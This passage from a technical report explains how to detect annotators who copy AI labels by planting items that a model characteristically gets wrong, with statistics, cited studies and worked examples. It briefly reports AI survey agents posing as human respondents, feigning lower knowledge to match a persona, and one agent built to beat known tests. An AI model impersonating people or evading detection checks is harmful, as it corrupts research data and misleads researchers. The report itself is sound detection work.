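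Yin and colleagues propose planting *sentinel tasks*, for which the AI's suggestion is deliberately wrong, and paying a bonus for each one that the annotator gets right. The incentive then depends on the size of the bonus and the share of planted tasks, rather than on the AI's usual accuracy. They suggest that an organiser who doesn't control the AI choose tasks that the AI can't do correctly.

Sentinel tasks are similar to diagnostic items but have a different purpose. An annotator who gets a sentinel task wrong loses the bonus whether or not the answer matches the AI's, whereas a test for copying counts only wrong answers that match the AI's.

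### A ranking and a test

The conditioned score and a test with diagnostic items need different information and support different conclusions.

| | Conditioned score | Diagnostic items |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Not needed | Needed for the planted items |
| Other people's labels | Several annotators must label the same items | Unaided people must label the planted items to establish *p* |
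| Model's answers | Needed for some or all of the ordinary items | Needed for the planted items, several times each |
| Random guessing | Scores about zero, like copying | Produces few matches |
| Result | A ranking of annotators by what their labels add to the model's | The probability of so many matches if the annotator did not use the model |

The score's main advantage is that it works on subjective tasks such as judging toxicity, where an organiser may be unable to establish a correct label. It also uses ordinary items rather than planted ones, which annotators might recognise.

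But a low score has several possible causes. In the toxicity example, an annotator who copies 30% of the time and works honestly on the rest would score about 0.14 instead of 0.21. Someone who never uses a model but guesses 30% of the time would also score 0.14. Copying and guessing are much easier to tell apart with the charger message. The copier chooses "faulty product" about 30% of the time, while someone who picks one of the six categories at random on 30% of items, and otherwise works honestly, chooses it about 8% of the time.

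The organiser also has no obvious threshold for flagging someone. An honest annotator's score depends on their skill, the difficulty of their items, and how many of their peers copy. In the toxicity example, an honest annotator scores zero on average when paired with a copier, so their score falls from 0.21 to 0.16 if 20% of the others copy. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the original annotators scored below the average cheater.

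The AUC doesn't give a threshold either, because it measures only how well the scores rank people. If the scores of honest annotators and cheaters both followed bell curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.85, a threshold that caught half the cheaters would also flag about 7% of honest annotators. The real scores may not have that shape. To find the false-positive rate, the organiser would need scores from people known to have worked without a model, on similar items and with similar peers.

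Testing whether an annotator's score is above zero is easier. A score clearly above zero suggests that the annotator's labels contain information that the model's answers don't. This may be enough for an organiser who wants to know whether an annotator contributes anything. It doesn't show that the labels are independent of the model, since the person who copied 30% of the time would also pass, given enough items.

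The conditioned score also becomes less useful as the model gets more accurate. If the model is right about 98% of the comments in each group, even two perfect annotators score only about 0.04, because they differ from a copier on two comments in every 100. Planting 20 diagnostic items would give the organiser 20 chances to see the difference, if the model makes that many characteristic errors.

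## How distinctive a model's errors are

Twenty diagnostic items are useful only if the target model gets all twenty wrong and repeats each wrong answer when an annotator asks. Otherwise the reproduction rate *r* will be low. Unaided people must also seldom give the same wrong answers, or the comparison rate *p* will be high. An organiser who wants to know which model an annotator used also needs errors that other models don't share. Most of the evidence on these requirements comes from benchmarks, which are sets of questions for comparing models. Like annotation tasks, multiple-choice benchmarks offer a fixed list of answers, but they usually test knowledge rather than judgment.

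### Measuring shared errors

A measure of shared errors has to subtract the agreement that two labellers' accuracy alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, did this with *error consistency*, which they used to compare image-recognition networks with people. It counts an item as agreement if both labellers are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

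*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

and error consistency is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means the two labellers agree no more than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same items.

The invented copier in this report's first table labels 1,000 items with 90% accuracy, copying a fifth of the labels from a model that is also 90% accurate. Both are right on 828 items and both are wrong on 28, so the observed agreement is 0.856. The expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01, or 0.82. Error consistency is (0.856 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.2. It is 0 for the person who works alone with the same accuracy.

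Goel and colleagues use the same form of calculation but count only identical answers as agreement. With *n* wrong options per item, their expected agreement is *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/*n*. The copier gives the model's answer on about 850 items, the expected agreement is 0.812, and the result is again 0.2. Both measures equal the copying rate here because the copier is exactly as accurate as the model, so copying doesn't change the expected agreement.

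The two measures differ when some items are hard for everyone. Suppose two labellers fail on the same 100 items in 1,000 but choose among five wrong labels at random. They then give the same wrong label on only about 20 of them. Error consistency is 1, while the measure from Goel and colleagues is 0.57. The latter can also use a model's probabilities for each option instead of a single answer. If one model labels the charger message "faulty product" 90% of the time and "return" 10% of the time, and another gives each label 50% of the time, their agreement is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.5.

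Like Dong and colleagues' formula for websites, the measure assumes that independent labellers spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. It therefore overstates the connection between two labellers who independently chose the same tempting wrong option.

### How far models share their errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they calculated how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong.

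| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 0.127 | 0.33 |
| Pairs above the random figure | 100% | 97.5% |

The random figures differ because HELM questions have three wrong options, while most of the Hugging Face questions have nine.

Tempting wrong options could explain much of the agreement. Suppose every model that missed a HELM question chose the same wrong option three times in four, and otherwise split evenly between the other two. Pairs of models would then agree 59% of the time even if they chose independently. The average agreement of 0.60 therefore shows that models tend to choose the same wrong options, but not that they share anything that people lack.

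Kim and colleagues then used regression to see which pairs of models agreed most. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate and a shared base architecture about 8. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2 points. Two models there that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more than two average ones. Goel and colleagues, using their own measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

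A third dataset, in which twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, is closer to annotation. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the 1,800 résumé-job pairs by hand. The models' differences from these human ratings were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for models of average accuracy from different developers. Sharing a developer made no significant difference. But each comparison subtracts the same human rating from both models' ratings, so any mistake or quirk in that rating makes the models appear to err together.

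Two studies from 2026 include newer models. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) gave 38 models questions from ten benchmarks and collected five answers to each question from each model. To compare two models on a question, they pair each answer from one with each answer from the other, which gives 25 pairs. They then divide the number of pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. For example, suppose one model gives wrong answer B four times and the right answer once, and another gives B three times and the right answer twice. Both are right in 2 of the 25 pairs, which leaves 23 with at least one wrong answer. Both answers are B in 12 of those, so the rate is 12/23, or 0.52.

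On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, four example pairs of models from across the distribution had rates from 0.021 to 0.465. If the two models in a pair are equally accurate, each repeats 2% to 4% of the other's wrong answers at a rate of 0.021, and 47% to 63% at a rate of 0.465.

Tieman and Markou also corrected for tempting wrong options, using the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question coincide. After this correction, the average pair still agreed more than expected, by about 14% of the maximum possible excess. Some of this excess comes from models failing on the same hard questions, because the correction treats the two models' chances of failing as independent. The excess was about twice as large for pairs whose free-form writing had a similar sequential structure (0.167) as for pairs that wrote most differently (0.086). An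 organiser could use similarity in writing as a rough guide to which other models might share the target's errors.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This average overstates how alike the models' errors are if it includes questions that only one model failed, since agreement on those is automatic.

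Some errors also came from the questions. Several of the hardest ones referred to a document the models didn't have, one depended on a court ruling made after their training, and one had an answer option that contradicted itself. Models also tended to miss questions where the right answer was "none of the above" or "both". An organiser who selected questions only because many models failed them would collect faults like these along with real errors.

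In the same data, all 15 models got the same 95 questions right and the same 5 wrong, and they split on the other 205. When two models both get a question wrong, they usually give the same wrong answer, but they often fail on different questions. An annotator's matches can therefore point to a particular model mainly through which questions they occur on.

Manrique and colleagues grouped models by how often they gave the same answers, and found that the models grouped by ability rather than by developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the comparison includes correct answers, so models of similar accuracy would be grouped together even if their errors were unrelated. The result is therefore consistent with the small developer effects in Kim and colleagues' data, but adds little evidence for them.

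### Whether a model repeats its mistakes

A chatbot normally draws each answer at random from a range of possibilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary, and at zero the model always takes the most probable next word. Manrique and colleagues set it to zero so that others could reproduce their results. An organiser who does the same may see "faulty product" twenty times in a row and still not know how often an annotator would get it from an ordinary chat window.

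In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) sampled several small models repeatedly. Llama 3 8B answered 173 questions correctly in more than 5% but fewer than 95% of 100 attempts. Qwen2.5 7B had 43 such questions. Wrong answers to these questions may be too unstable to serve as characteristic errors.

A list of errors is specific to both the model and the way it was asked, so the method also matters. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Qwen2.5 72B got 435 of 3,202 questions wrong when it chose a letter from a list of options. It got 1,323 wrong when the researchers instead scored how probable it found the text of each option without showing it the others, although no annotator would use this second method.

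Even the order of the options can cause errors unrelated to their content. Ali gave 24 models the same 500 questions four times, moving the options so that the correct answer appeared at every letter. Apart from overall skill, the strongest shared pattern in the models' right and wrong answers followed the letter of the correct answer. When a question's correct answer moved from B to C, the question behaved like others whose answer had been at C (correlations of 0.60 to 0.64) and showed little correlation with its own behaviour in the original order (−0.06 to 0.16).

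Much of this pattern came from one model, Llama 3.2 1B, which answered "A" in 81% of its replies to the original order. Gemma 2 9B was about equally accurate wherever the correct option appeared. A strong bias towards one letter may therefore be rare among the models that annotators are likely to use, but it can lead an organiser to mistake an error for a characteristic one. If "faulty product" is option A in the shop's list and the model picks A whenever it is unsure, it will choose "faulty product" every time the organiser asks. An annotator who lists the categories in another order will get a different answer, so the true *r* is much lower than the organiser's estimate.

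Rotating the answer options detects guessing by letter. Ali counted a four-option question as correct only if the model was right in all four orders. The correct answer has a different letter in each order, so a model that guesses by letter has a (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256, chance of passing if it has no favourite letter, and a lower chance if it has one. The same limit applies to its chance of choosing any particular wrong answer in all four orders. An organiser who keeps only errors that persist in every order will therefore keep very few that come from guessing by letter.

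Ali found two other sources of misleading patterns. When all the questions in one round shared the random numbers that determine the model's choices, the model got unrelated questions right or wrong together. The same happened when the questions shared a set of worked examples, partly because Llama 3 8B copied the examples' answer letters. The patterns disappeared when every answer had its own random numbers. An organiser should likewise generate each repeat independently. Annotators who use a model may not get independent answers, because pasting fifty messages into one conversation lets earlier messages and answers influence later ones.

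*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* made small changes to the wording of the prompts for its text-classification tasks. For most models, the labels changed significantly more on texts that human coders had disagreed on. A model's answer is therefore more likely to be stable on items that people find clear, though that answer will usually be correct.

None of these studies measures *r* for a model as an annotator would use it. A commercial chatbot may have hidden instructions, memory of earlier conversations and web access, which Manrique and colleagues deliberately excluded. Its developer may also update it during the labelling task. The organiser therefore has to measure *r* on the service annotators are likely to use, while they are using it.

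### Whether people make the same mistakes

Image recognition is the most favourable case for the test. Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with sixteen networks on altered pictures, such as line drawings and objects with another object's texture. The networks' errors were more consistent with one another than the people's were. Error consistency between people and networks was close to zero for the line drawings and the altered textures. If language models were like this, most of their errors that reappeared in human labels would be good evidence of AI use. But those networks learned from labelled photographs, while language models learn from text that people wrote, including people's mistakes.

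*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* used school questions with three wrong options each, along with data on what share of students had chosen each one. When models chose a letter and got it wrong, they picked the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, depending on the model, and the least common one 12% to 19% of the time. Choosing among the wrong options at random would give 33% for each. The overlap was weaker when the researchers scored each option's text separately, and 39% to 44% of errors fell on the most common wrong answer.

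When Qwen2.5 72B answered incorrectly, the option it chose was on average 78% as popular with students as the most popular wrong option. It chose the most popular wrong option in 59% of its errors, so its choices in the remaining errors must have averaged about 47% of that option's popularity. Even those remaining errors were often common among students.

About 68 of its 435 errors fell on the option the fewest students chose. That is one possible diagnostic item for every 47 questions, before checking whether the model repeats the error. Students got about 40% of the questions wrong, so on average at most about 13% of them chose the least popular of the three wrong options. Some of the 68 errors may therefore have a *p* well above the 0.04 of the charger message. Students sitting a test may also err more than annotators who understand their task. The models were open ones from 2024 that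 made many more mistakes than current ones.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, thirteen models and three doctoral students sorted texts from 14 political-science studies into two categories. The researchers compared each model with one student at a time, separating the texts on which the other two students agreed from those on which they disagreed. On the seven tasks with more reliable human labels, the models matched the student on about 89% of the texts in the first group and about 66% in the second.

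The models also disagreed with one another mainly on texts that divided people. When the students were unanimous, the average disagreement was about the same as if one of the 13 models had dissented on half the texts and none on the rest. When the students were split, it was as if two of the 13 had dissented on nearly every text. So when a model's label differs from a person's, people often disagree about that text too. Such a text has a high *p*, and its supposedly correct label may be open to dispute.

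Some disagreements remain on the clear texts, and these are the most likely source of characteristic errors. But the 11% overstates how many there are, because it includes cases where the third student disagreed with everyone else. Two-category tasks also make poor diagnostic items because there is only one wrong label, so anyone who mislabels a text the model got wrong will match the model.

### How many errors point to one model

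No published study appears to have counted how many of a current model's errors are repeatable, rare among people and specific to that model. The available figures allow only a rough estimate, because they come from different models and different questions.

Of 100 errors by a model like Qwen2.5 72B, about 16 would fall on the wrong answer that people choose least. These errors could help show AI use in general, though fewer will remain after checking that the model repeats them. If the model's closest rival repeats 47% to 63% of its errors, as in the most similar GPQA Diamond examples, between 6 and 9 of the 16 could distinguish the model from that rival. Errors unique to one model are much rarer. If ten other models each repeated 30% of the target's errors at random, only about 3% would be unique to the target, or about one in every two sets of 16. The true share is probably somewhat higher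 because models tend to fail on the same hard questions, but an organiser is unlikely to find many.

A set of errors can identify a model even if no single error is unique to it. The table shows the expected number of matches on 20 diagnostic items for annotators who take every answer from one source. It uses the earlier *p* of 0.04 and *r* of 0.9. The values for the other models come from the two extreme GPQA Diamond pairs, assuming equal accuracy.

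| Source of the answers | Expected matches out of 20 |
|---|---|
| The annotator's own judgment | 0.8 |
| The target model | 18 |
| A model that errs much like the target | 9 to 13 |
| A model that errs very differently | fewer than 1 |

If the organiser has measured *p* correctly, a few matches would be strong evidence that the annotator did not work unaided, but they would do little to identify which model the annotator used. Nine matches could come from someone who copied the similar model throughout or from someone who copied the target on half the items. To distinguish these cases, the organiser has to look at which items matched, especially those that the similar model gets right.

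Identifying a developer looks harder than identifying a group of closely related models. In Kim and colleagues' benchmark data, sharing a developer adds only 2 to 7 points to the agreement, but two Meta models, one built on the other's language model, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. In Ali's data, the two pairs with the most similar results after allowing for skill were successive releases (Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini, and Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B). Shared errors may therefore point to a line of related releases without showing which one the annotator used.

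Models from different companies can also be almost impossible to tell apart. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They agreed on an even larger share of all 14,042 questions, which leaves fewer than 20 that an organiser could use to tell which model an annotator had copied. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

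## Choosing diagnostic items and the human comparison rate

No published study appears to have mixed items that a model characteristically gets wrong into annotators' regular work and then tested whether their labels matched the model's errors. The procedure below combines steps that researchers have tried separately in building benchmarks and screening online surveys. The remaining steps are based on reasoning alone.

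### From ordinary items to diagnostic ones

The organiser starts with items from the real task, such as last year's messages to the online shop. These items look like the rest of the work, so annotators have no reason to treat them differently. The model's mistakes on them are also the mistakes that would enter the labels if annotators copied its answers.

The search needs many messages. A model that mislabels 2% of them makes about 120 mistakes in 6,000. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* suggests, from its results on school questions, that 16% of those mistakes would be rare among people. At that rate, about 19 remain, and some of those will turn out to be unstable. Switching to a target model of a different size may not improve the share, because the smaller models in that study made more mistakes than the larger ones but resembled the students about as closely.

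Experts need to check only the messages where the target model disagrees with another model or with a trustworthy human label, not all 6,000. The human labels can't come from the annotators under suspicion, because a label copied from the model matches it even when the model is wrong. This method misses errors that both models make, but those errors provide little evidence about which model an annotator used.

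An organiser who writes the list of possible answers can also find items by adding the target model's usual wrong answer to the list. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses multiple-choice versions of two collections of maths problems, in which the wrong options similarly came from the errors of at least 50 open-source models. The shop can't add an option because its six categories are fixed.

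The organiser asks the target model to classify each candidate message many times, in the ways an annotator might. Each time, the organiser starts a new conversation and pastes in the message with the six categories, varying their order. The organiser keeps only the messages that repeatedly produce the same wrong answer.

Experts then decide on the correct category without seeing the model's answer. This matters because items that models get wrong are unusually likely to be faulty. *MMGist* (2026) ran 12 models on 23,250 questions about images and found 695 that every model got wrong. Manual checks showed that 27.8% of these were defective, for instance because the question had more than one acceptable answer.

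Finally, unaided people label the remaining messages, and the organiser drops any that they often mislabel in the same way as the model. The table shows the results of these checks for four invented messages.

| Message | Model's answer in 20 queries | Experts | Unaided people who gave the model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The charger message | "Faulty product" 19 times | All chose "return" | 1 of 50 | Kept |
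| "You took the delivery fee twice." | "Delivery" 20 times | All chose "billing" | 14 of 50 | Dropped because it misleads people |
| "I can't log in to see my bill." | "Billing" 11 times, "account" 9 times | Not asked | Not asked | Dropped because the error is unstable |
| "The kettle leaks and I want my money back." | "Return" 20 times | Split between "return" and "faulty product" | Not asked | Dropped because it has no clear answer |

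### Measuring both rates again

On these figures, the charger message has a reproduction rate *r* of 0.95 and a comparison rate *p* of 0.02. The true *r* is probably lower and the true *p* probably higher, because the organiser kept the message for its high *r* and low *p*, and some messages pass such a check by luck.

The effect can be large. Suppose the model's true *r* is 0.7 on each of 200 messages. The organiser asks the model about each message ten times and keeps those with at least nine identical wrong answers. About 30 messages pass, and their average measured *r* is 0.92. Selection also makes the measured *p* too low. Suppose 10% of unaided people make the model's mistake on every message, and the organiser asks 20 people about each and keeps those with no more than one match. The average measured *p* of the messages that pass is about 0.03.

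The remedy is to measure both rates again on fresh data and use only the new figures. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of self-improving models, did this with maths problems. It gave a model eight tries at each of 10,999 problems, kept the 1,163 that the model solved about half the time, and then measured those again with 128 tries each. The average solve rate moved only from 0.52 to 0.55, but fewer problems were close to one half than the first measurement had indicated. The average stayed steady because the problems were selected from the middle of the range, where lucky and unlucky results roughly cancel out. An organiser who selects from the extremes can't rely on this cancellation.

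In the second round for the charger message, the model answers "faulty product" in 90 of 100 new queries, and 8 of 200 new people choose it. These results give the *r* of 0.9 and *p* of 0.04 used in earlier sections. A match is therefore about 22 times as likely from someone who always copies the model as from someone who never does, whereas the first-round figures would have suggested 48 times.

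The estimate of *p* is uncertain even with 200 people. Eight matches among them are compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 8%. If 50 people produce no matches, the true rate could still be as high as 6%.

The organiser then mixes the confirmed items, unmarked, with ordinary ones. The organiser should spread them over the whole job, since an annotator might use a model only at the end of a shift. Giving annotators different selections also makes it harder for them to identify the planted messages.

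### Why the comparison rate is the weakest point

An organiser who doubts *r* can check it by asking the model another hundred times, but checking *p* requires people whom no model has influenced, and such people have been hard to identify since late 2022.

Borrowing *p* from a similar item is also risky. In the third experiment of Vicente and Matute's *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, unaided people misclassified 4% of the tissue samples with 60% dark cells, but 13% of those with 40%. The two kinds should be equally difficult, because one colour outnumbers the other by the same margin. The researchers suggest that dark cells may stand out more, but they had not seen this effect in earlier studies with the same procedure. In the paper's first experiment, unaided psychology students misclassified only about 7% of the samples with 40% dark cells. Chance could explain the gap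 between 7% and 13%, but an organiser who took *p* from one group and applied it to the other might be wrong by a factor of two.

The test flags honest annotators if *p* is too low and misses copying if *p* is too high. The estimate can easily be too high when members of the comparison group secretly use the model too. If a fifth of their answers to the charger message came from the model, the measured *p* would be about 0.21 instead of 0.04. An annotator who copies 30% of the time, and so has a 0.30 chance of a match, would then hardly stand out.

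Wang and colleagues measured a milder form of this problem. Their method for detecting AI-written survey answers compares each respondent with five others known to be human. Its average AUC was 0.75, which fell to 0.73 when they replaced one of the five with an AI system and to 0.69 when they replaced two. The method also performed noticeably worse when the five came from a different survey.

### Old labels, supervised annotators and a placebo model

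An organiser can look for uninfluenced answers in three places, and each comparison leaves out different causes of dependence.

The first is labels people made before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Wang and colleagues similarly used surveys from before 2020 to be sure that a person had written every original answer. Earlier labellers could not have pasted messages into a chatbot, seen its suggestions, or picked up habits from it, but they could still have misread a confusing message in the same way as a model. If today's labellers match the model more often than the earlier ones did, the excess reflects the combined effect of all three influences, provided nothing else has changed.

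But the old messages and their labels may be in the model's training data. If the model learned the correct labels, it will no longer make the errors that the organiser needs. If it learned the labellers' mistakes, the old labels will match its errors because the model copied the labellers. Each message may also have only three or five old labels, too few to tell a *p* of 0.04 from one of 0.15, so old labels are better for estimating an average over many items. The shop's products, customers and labelling instructions may also have changed since the messages were labelled.

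Today's annotators can also label the items under supervision, in a room or on a video call. This prevents them from consulting a model, but it doesn't remove habits they acquired from one. Comparing their labels with those of unsupervised annotators therefore isolates the effect of consulting a model while labeling. The best design has the same people work both with and without supervision, with different items assigned at random to each session, so that differences in skill cancel out.

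The estimate of the AI's influence depends heavily on the comparison group. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, unwarned participants misclassified 35% of the critical samples with the AI on and 24% once it was off, compared with 6% for people who never had it. The AI's influence is 11 percentage points when measured against the participants' own later work, but 29 points when measured against people who never had the AI. The 18-point difference is the habit that remained after the AI was turned off. The AI was always wrong about the same kind of sample, which makes a habit easy to learn. A chatbot's scattered errors in sorting messages would probably leave a weaker habit.

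Supervised people may also try harder than they would at home, which would make *p* too low and cause the test to flag honest annotators who were tired. Supervision can also stop people from doing harmless things like looking up a product name. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), Rilla, Werner and colleagues consider live supervised sessions the most reliable form of verification, but note that these sessions need far more staff and that recording people raises privacy concerns.

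The third comparison uses a placebo model, which is one the annotators can't have used, such as a model that a company trained but never released. The organiser finds its characteristic errors by the same procedure, adds the items that produce them to the same job, and counts how often annotators make the same errors. Nobody could have copied this model's answers, so any excess above the expected rate must have another explanation.

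For example, suppose 200 annotators each label 20 items based on the target model's errors and 20 based on the placebo's. If the comparison rate *p* is 0.04 for every item, each set should produce about 160 matches. Suppose there are actually 400 matches with the target and 320 with the placebo. The 160 extra placebo matches suggest that the comparison rates were too low, perhaps because the people who supplied them were more careful than the annotators. If the rates for the target's items are too low by the same amount, only 80 of the 240 extra target matches are evidence of copying from the target model.

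This comparison controls for tiredness and carelessness because the same people label both sets in the same conditions. It may also control for misleading websites, if both models learned from them.

Choosing the placebo model is difficult. A close relative of the target model makes many of the same errors, so annotators who copied the target would also match the placebo, and the comparison would hide their copying. The organiser can avoid this by using only placebo items that the target model gets right. But a model that makes very different errors from the target may also have less in common with people, which would make it a poor guide to how often honest annotators make the target's mistakes.

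| Comparison | What an excess of matches with the target reflects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from before late 2022 | Pasting, displayed suggestions and habits from earlier use | The model may have trained on the items |
| Supervised annotators today | Pasting and displayed suggestions | People may try harder when watched |
| Placebo model | Influence from the target, with shared causes removed if they affect both sets equally | The placebo may err too much like the target, or too little like people |

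None of these comparisons can distinguish annotators who paste in a model's answer from those who are swayed by a suggestion on the screen. If the organiser's own software shows the suggestions, the organiser can hide them from a randomly chosen group of annotators and measure how much less often that group's labels match the model's mistakes.

### What trick questions have achieved in surveys

Survey researchers have long included questions to catch bad respondents, usually attention checks. An attention check might tell respondents to choose "strongly agree", so anyone who reads it will pass. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* argues that the assumption behind such checks, that careful and coherent answers are good data, no longer holds.

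Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, gave 20 published attention checks to his automated respondent 300 times each. It made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. This is unsurprising because the checks are meant to catch careless respondents, and a language model processes every word. A diagnostic item has to be easy for an attentive person but not for the model.

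Another kind of trick question is a request for something that a model can do and most people can't, such as writing a program in an old computer language. Westwood's respondent declined 97.7% of these requests. It also adjusted its apparent knowledge to the person it was imitating. It named 95.5% of US state capitals correctly as someone with a postgraduate degree and 30% as someone who had not finished high school. An annotator who told a model to imitate a particular person might therefore get different errors from the ones the organiser recorded.

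A picture test comes closer to a diagnostic item. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026), Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues had nine AI agents each complete a survey 40 times. One page showed a plain drawing of a duck in the style of the duck-rabbit illusion, which people can see as either animal. An agent failed if it claimed the picture was the illusion.

The failure rate ranged from 0% to 43% across agents and averaged about 14%. The agent with the highest rate could not see the page as an image, so it may have been guessing. The four agents that could see it failed 0%, 3%, 18% and 25% of the time. These rates are far below the charger message's *r* of 0.9, so a correct answer would be almost no evidence that a person had answered. To use the picture as a diagnostic item, an organiser would also have to know how often people fail it. Every agent failed at least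 one check in the study, but no single check caught every agent.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tests to 211 people in person, to several AI agents, and to respondents from seven online platforms. Some tests had failure rates above 16% among the in-person group, which made them useless for detecting AI. The researchers kept five tests that fewer than 2% of people failed and that caught more than 40% of the commercial agents. In the in-person group, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk.

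The researchers used the same 211 people to choose the tests and to estimate the 2.4% rate, so that figure may be slightly too low. The bias is probably small, because the rejected tests were clearly unsuitable, either catching few agents or causing many people to fail. A bigger weakness in the comparison with the platforms is that, as the researchers point out, people at home can look up answers or paste text, which an assistant in the room would prevent, and some may have failed for this reason.

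These results concern agents that fill in a whole survey, while the main worry in annotation is a person who asks a model for some of the answers. The most effective test checked typing, and others used instructions that only software would notice. A person who reads a category off a phone and enters it would pass all of these. When a person assisted one of the commercial agents, the five tests caught it in only 67% of attempts, although the researchers suspect that a flaw in the survey's design lowered this figure. They say their tests may miss people who use a model to improve their own answers. A diagnostic item works the same way whether a person or an agent enters the answer, because the evidence is in the answer itself.

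### Items that stop working

Models improve, and an item is useless once the target model gets it right. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) gives the best scores on several benchmarks at their release and in early 2025. The best score rose from 6.2% to 94.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems from 2021, and from 38.8% to 79.7% on GPQA, the science questions from 2023.

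These scores suggest that an organiser will have to keep replacing items as new models come out, but they are the best scores of successive models, so they don't show how long one model keeps making the same mistake. Replacement items are also becoming harder to find. In *MMGist*, about half of the 23,250 questions had an average accuracy above 90%, and only about 500 sound questions were too hard for all 12 models.

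When a model update makes an item outdated, *r* falls and the test loses power. If an update cuts *r* on the charger message from 0.9 to 0.2, an annotator who copies everything will match on it only a fifth of the time. The false-positive rate doesn't change, because it depends on how often unaided people make the mistake. The organiser should measure *r* at regular intervals during the job and record the dates, so that each label can be judged against the model's answers at the time. Annotators on free and paid versions of a chatbot may also be using different models on the same day.

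Items can also leak. Annotators may discuss them, and a company may train its next model on conversations in which the organiser or an annotator pasted an item. In the study by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, the tests caught every attempt by agents whose designers knew nothing about the tests, but never caught the one agent whose designer knew everything about them. That agent cost more than six times the participant's fee to run. The researchers advise others to vary their tests. Rilla, Werner and colleagues likewise expect questions that exploit current models' weaknesses to give only temporary protection unless researchers keep updating the questions.

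An organiser can slow the leaks by retiring an item after a limited number of uses, and by publishing the method but not the messages. Understanding why the model fails can also help the organiser find new items. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* describes some frequent failures as general patterns, such as "rounding up primes". If the charger message fools the model because it mentions a working new product before an uncollected old one, the organiser can look for other messages with that structure. Each new message still needs its own *p* and *r*.

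### Fairness to annotators

Organisers can tell annotators in advance that the job contains check items, and whether they may use AI, without revealing which items are the checks. This is fairer than a secret test and may reduce copying, but it can also change how people work. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites evidence that attention checks make people deliberate more, and other research that found no effect on how they answer rating scales. Rilla, Werner and colleagues warn that people may behave differently just because they expect AI to be involved, and that tighter controls can strengthen this reaction. The comparison group should therefore receive the same notice as the annotators, or *p* will be measured under different conditions.

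Even on good diagnostic items, some honest annotators will make the same mistakes as the model. With 20 items and a *p* of 0.04, about 56% of annotators who never use a model will match at least one of its mistakes. A single match is therefore no reason to question an annotator or withhold their pay.

An average *p* can also hide a group that finds the items much harder. For example, if 90% of annotators are native English speakers who choose "faulty product" 2% of the time, and the other 10% read English as a second language and choose it 22% of the time, the average is still 0.04. If all 20 items are like this, a second-language reader who works alone will produce about 4.4 matches, as many as a native speaker who copies just over a fifth of the model's answers. The organiser should measure *p* separately for each group, or drop items on which the groups differ.

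Second-language readers may also ask a chatbot to translate a message before they label it themselves. If the translation loses the point about the uncollected charger, they may choose "faulty product" without asking the model for a category. The label then depends on the model, even though the annotator may not have broken the job's rules.

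## Computing the test and its power

On a diagnostic item with comparison rate *p* and reproduction rate *r*, an annotator who copies a share *c* of the labels matches the target model with probability

μ = (1 − *c*)*p* + *cr*

μ equals *p* for someone who never copies. The charger message has a *p* of 0.04, but an organiser who needs 20 items will probably have to accept some that mislead more people. Most of the examples below therefore use a *p* of 0.10 and an *r* of 0.90 for every item.

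### Counting one annotator's matches

If answers to different items are independent, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution. An annotator who works alone on 20 of these items averages two matches. The table shows how often different annotators would reach each threshold.

| Matches needed for a flag | Never copies | Copies a fifth of items | Copies half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3% | 62% | 99% |
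| 6 | 1.1% | 42% | 98% |
| 7 | 0.24% | 25% | 94% |
| 8 | 0.04% | 12% | 87% |

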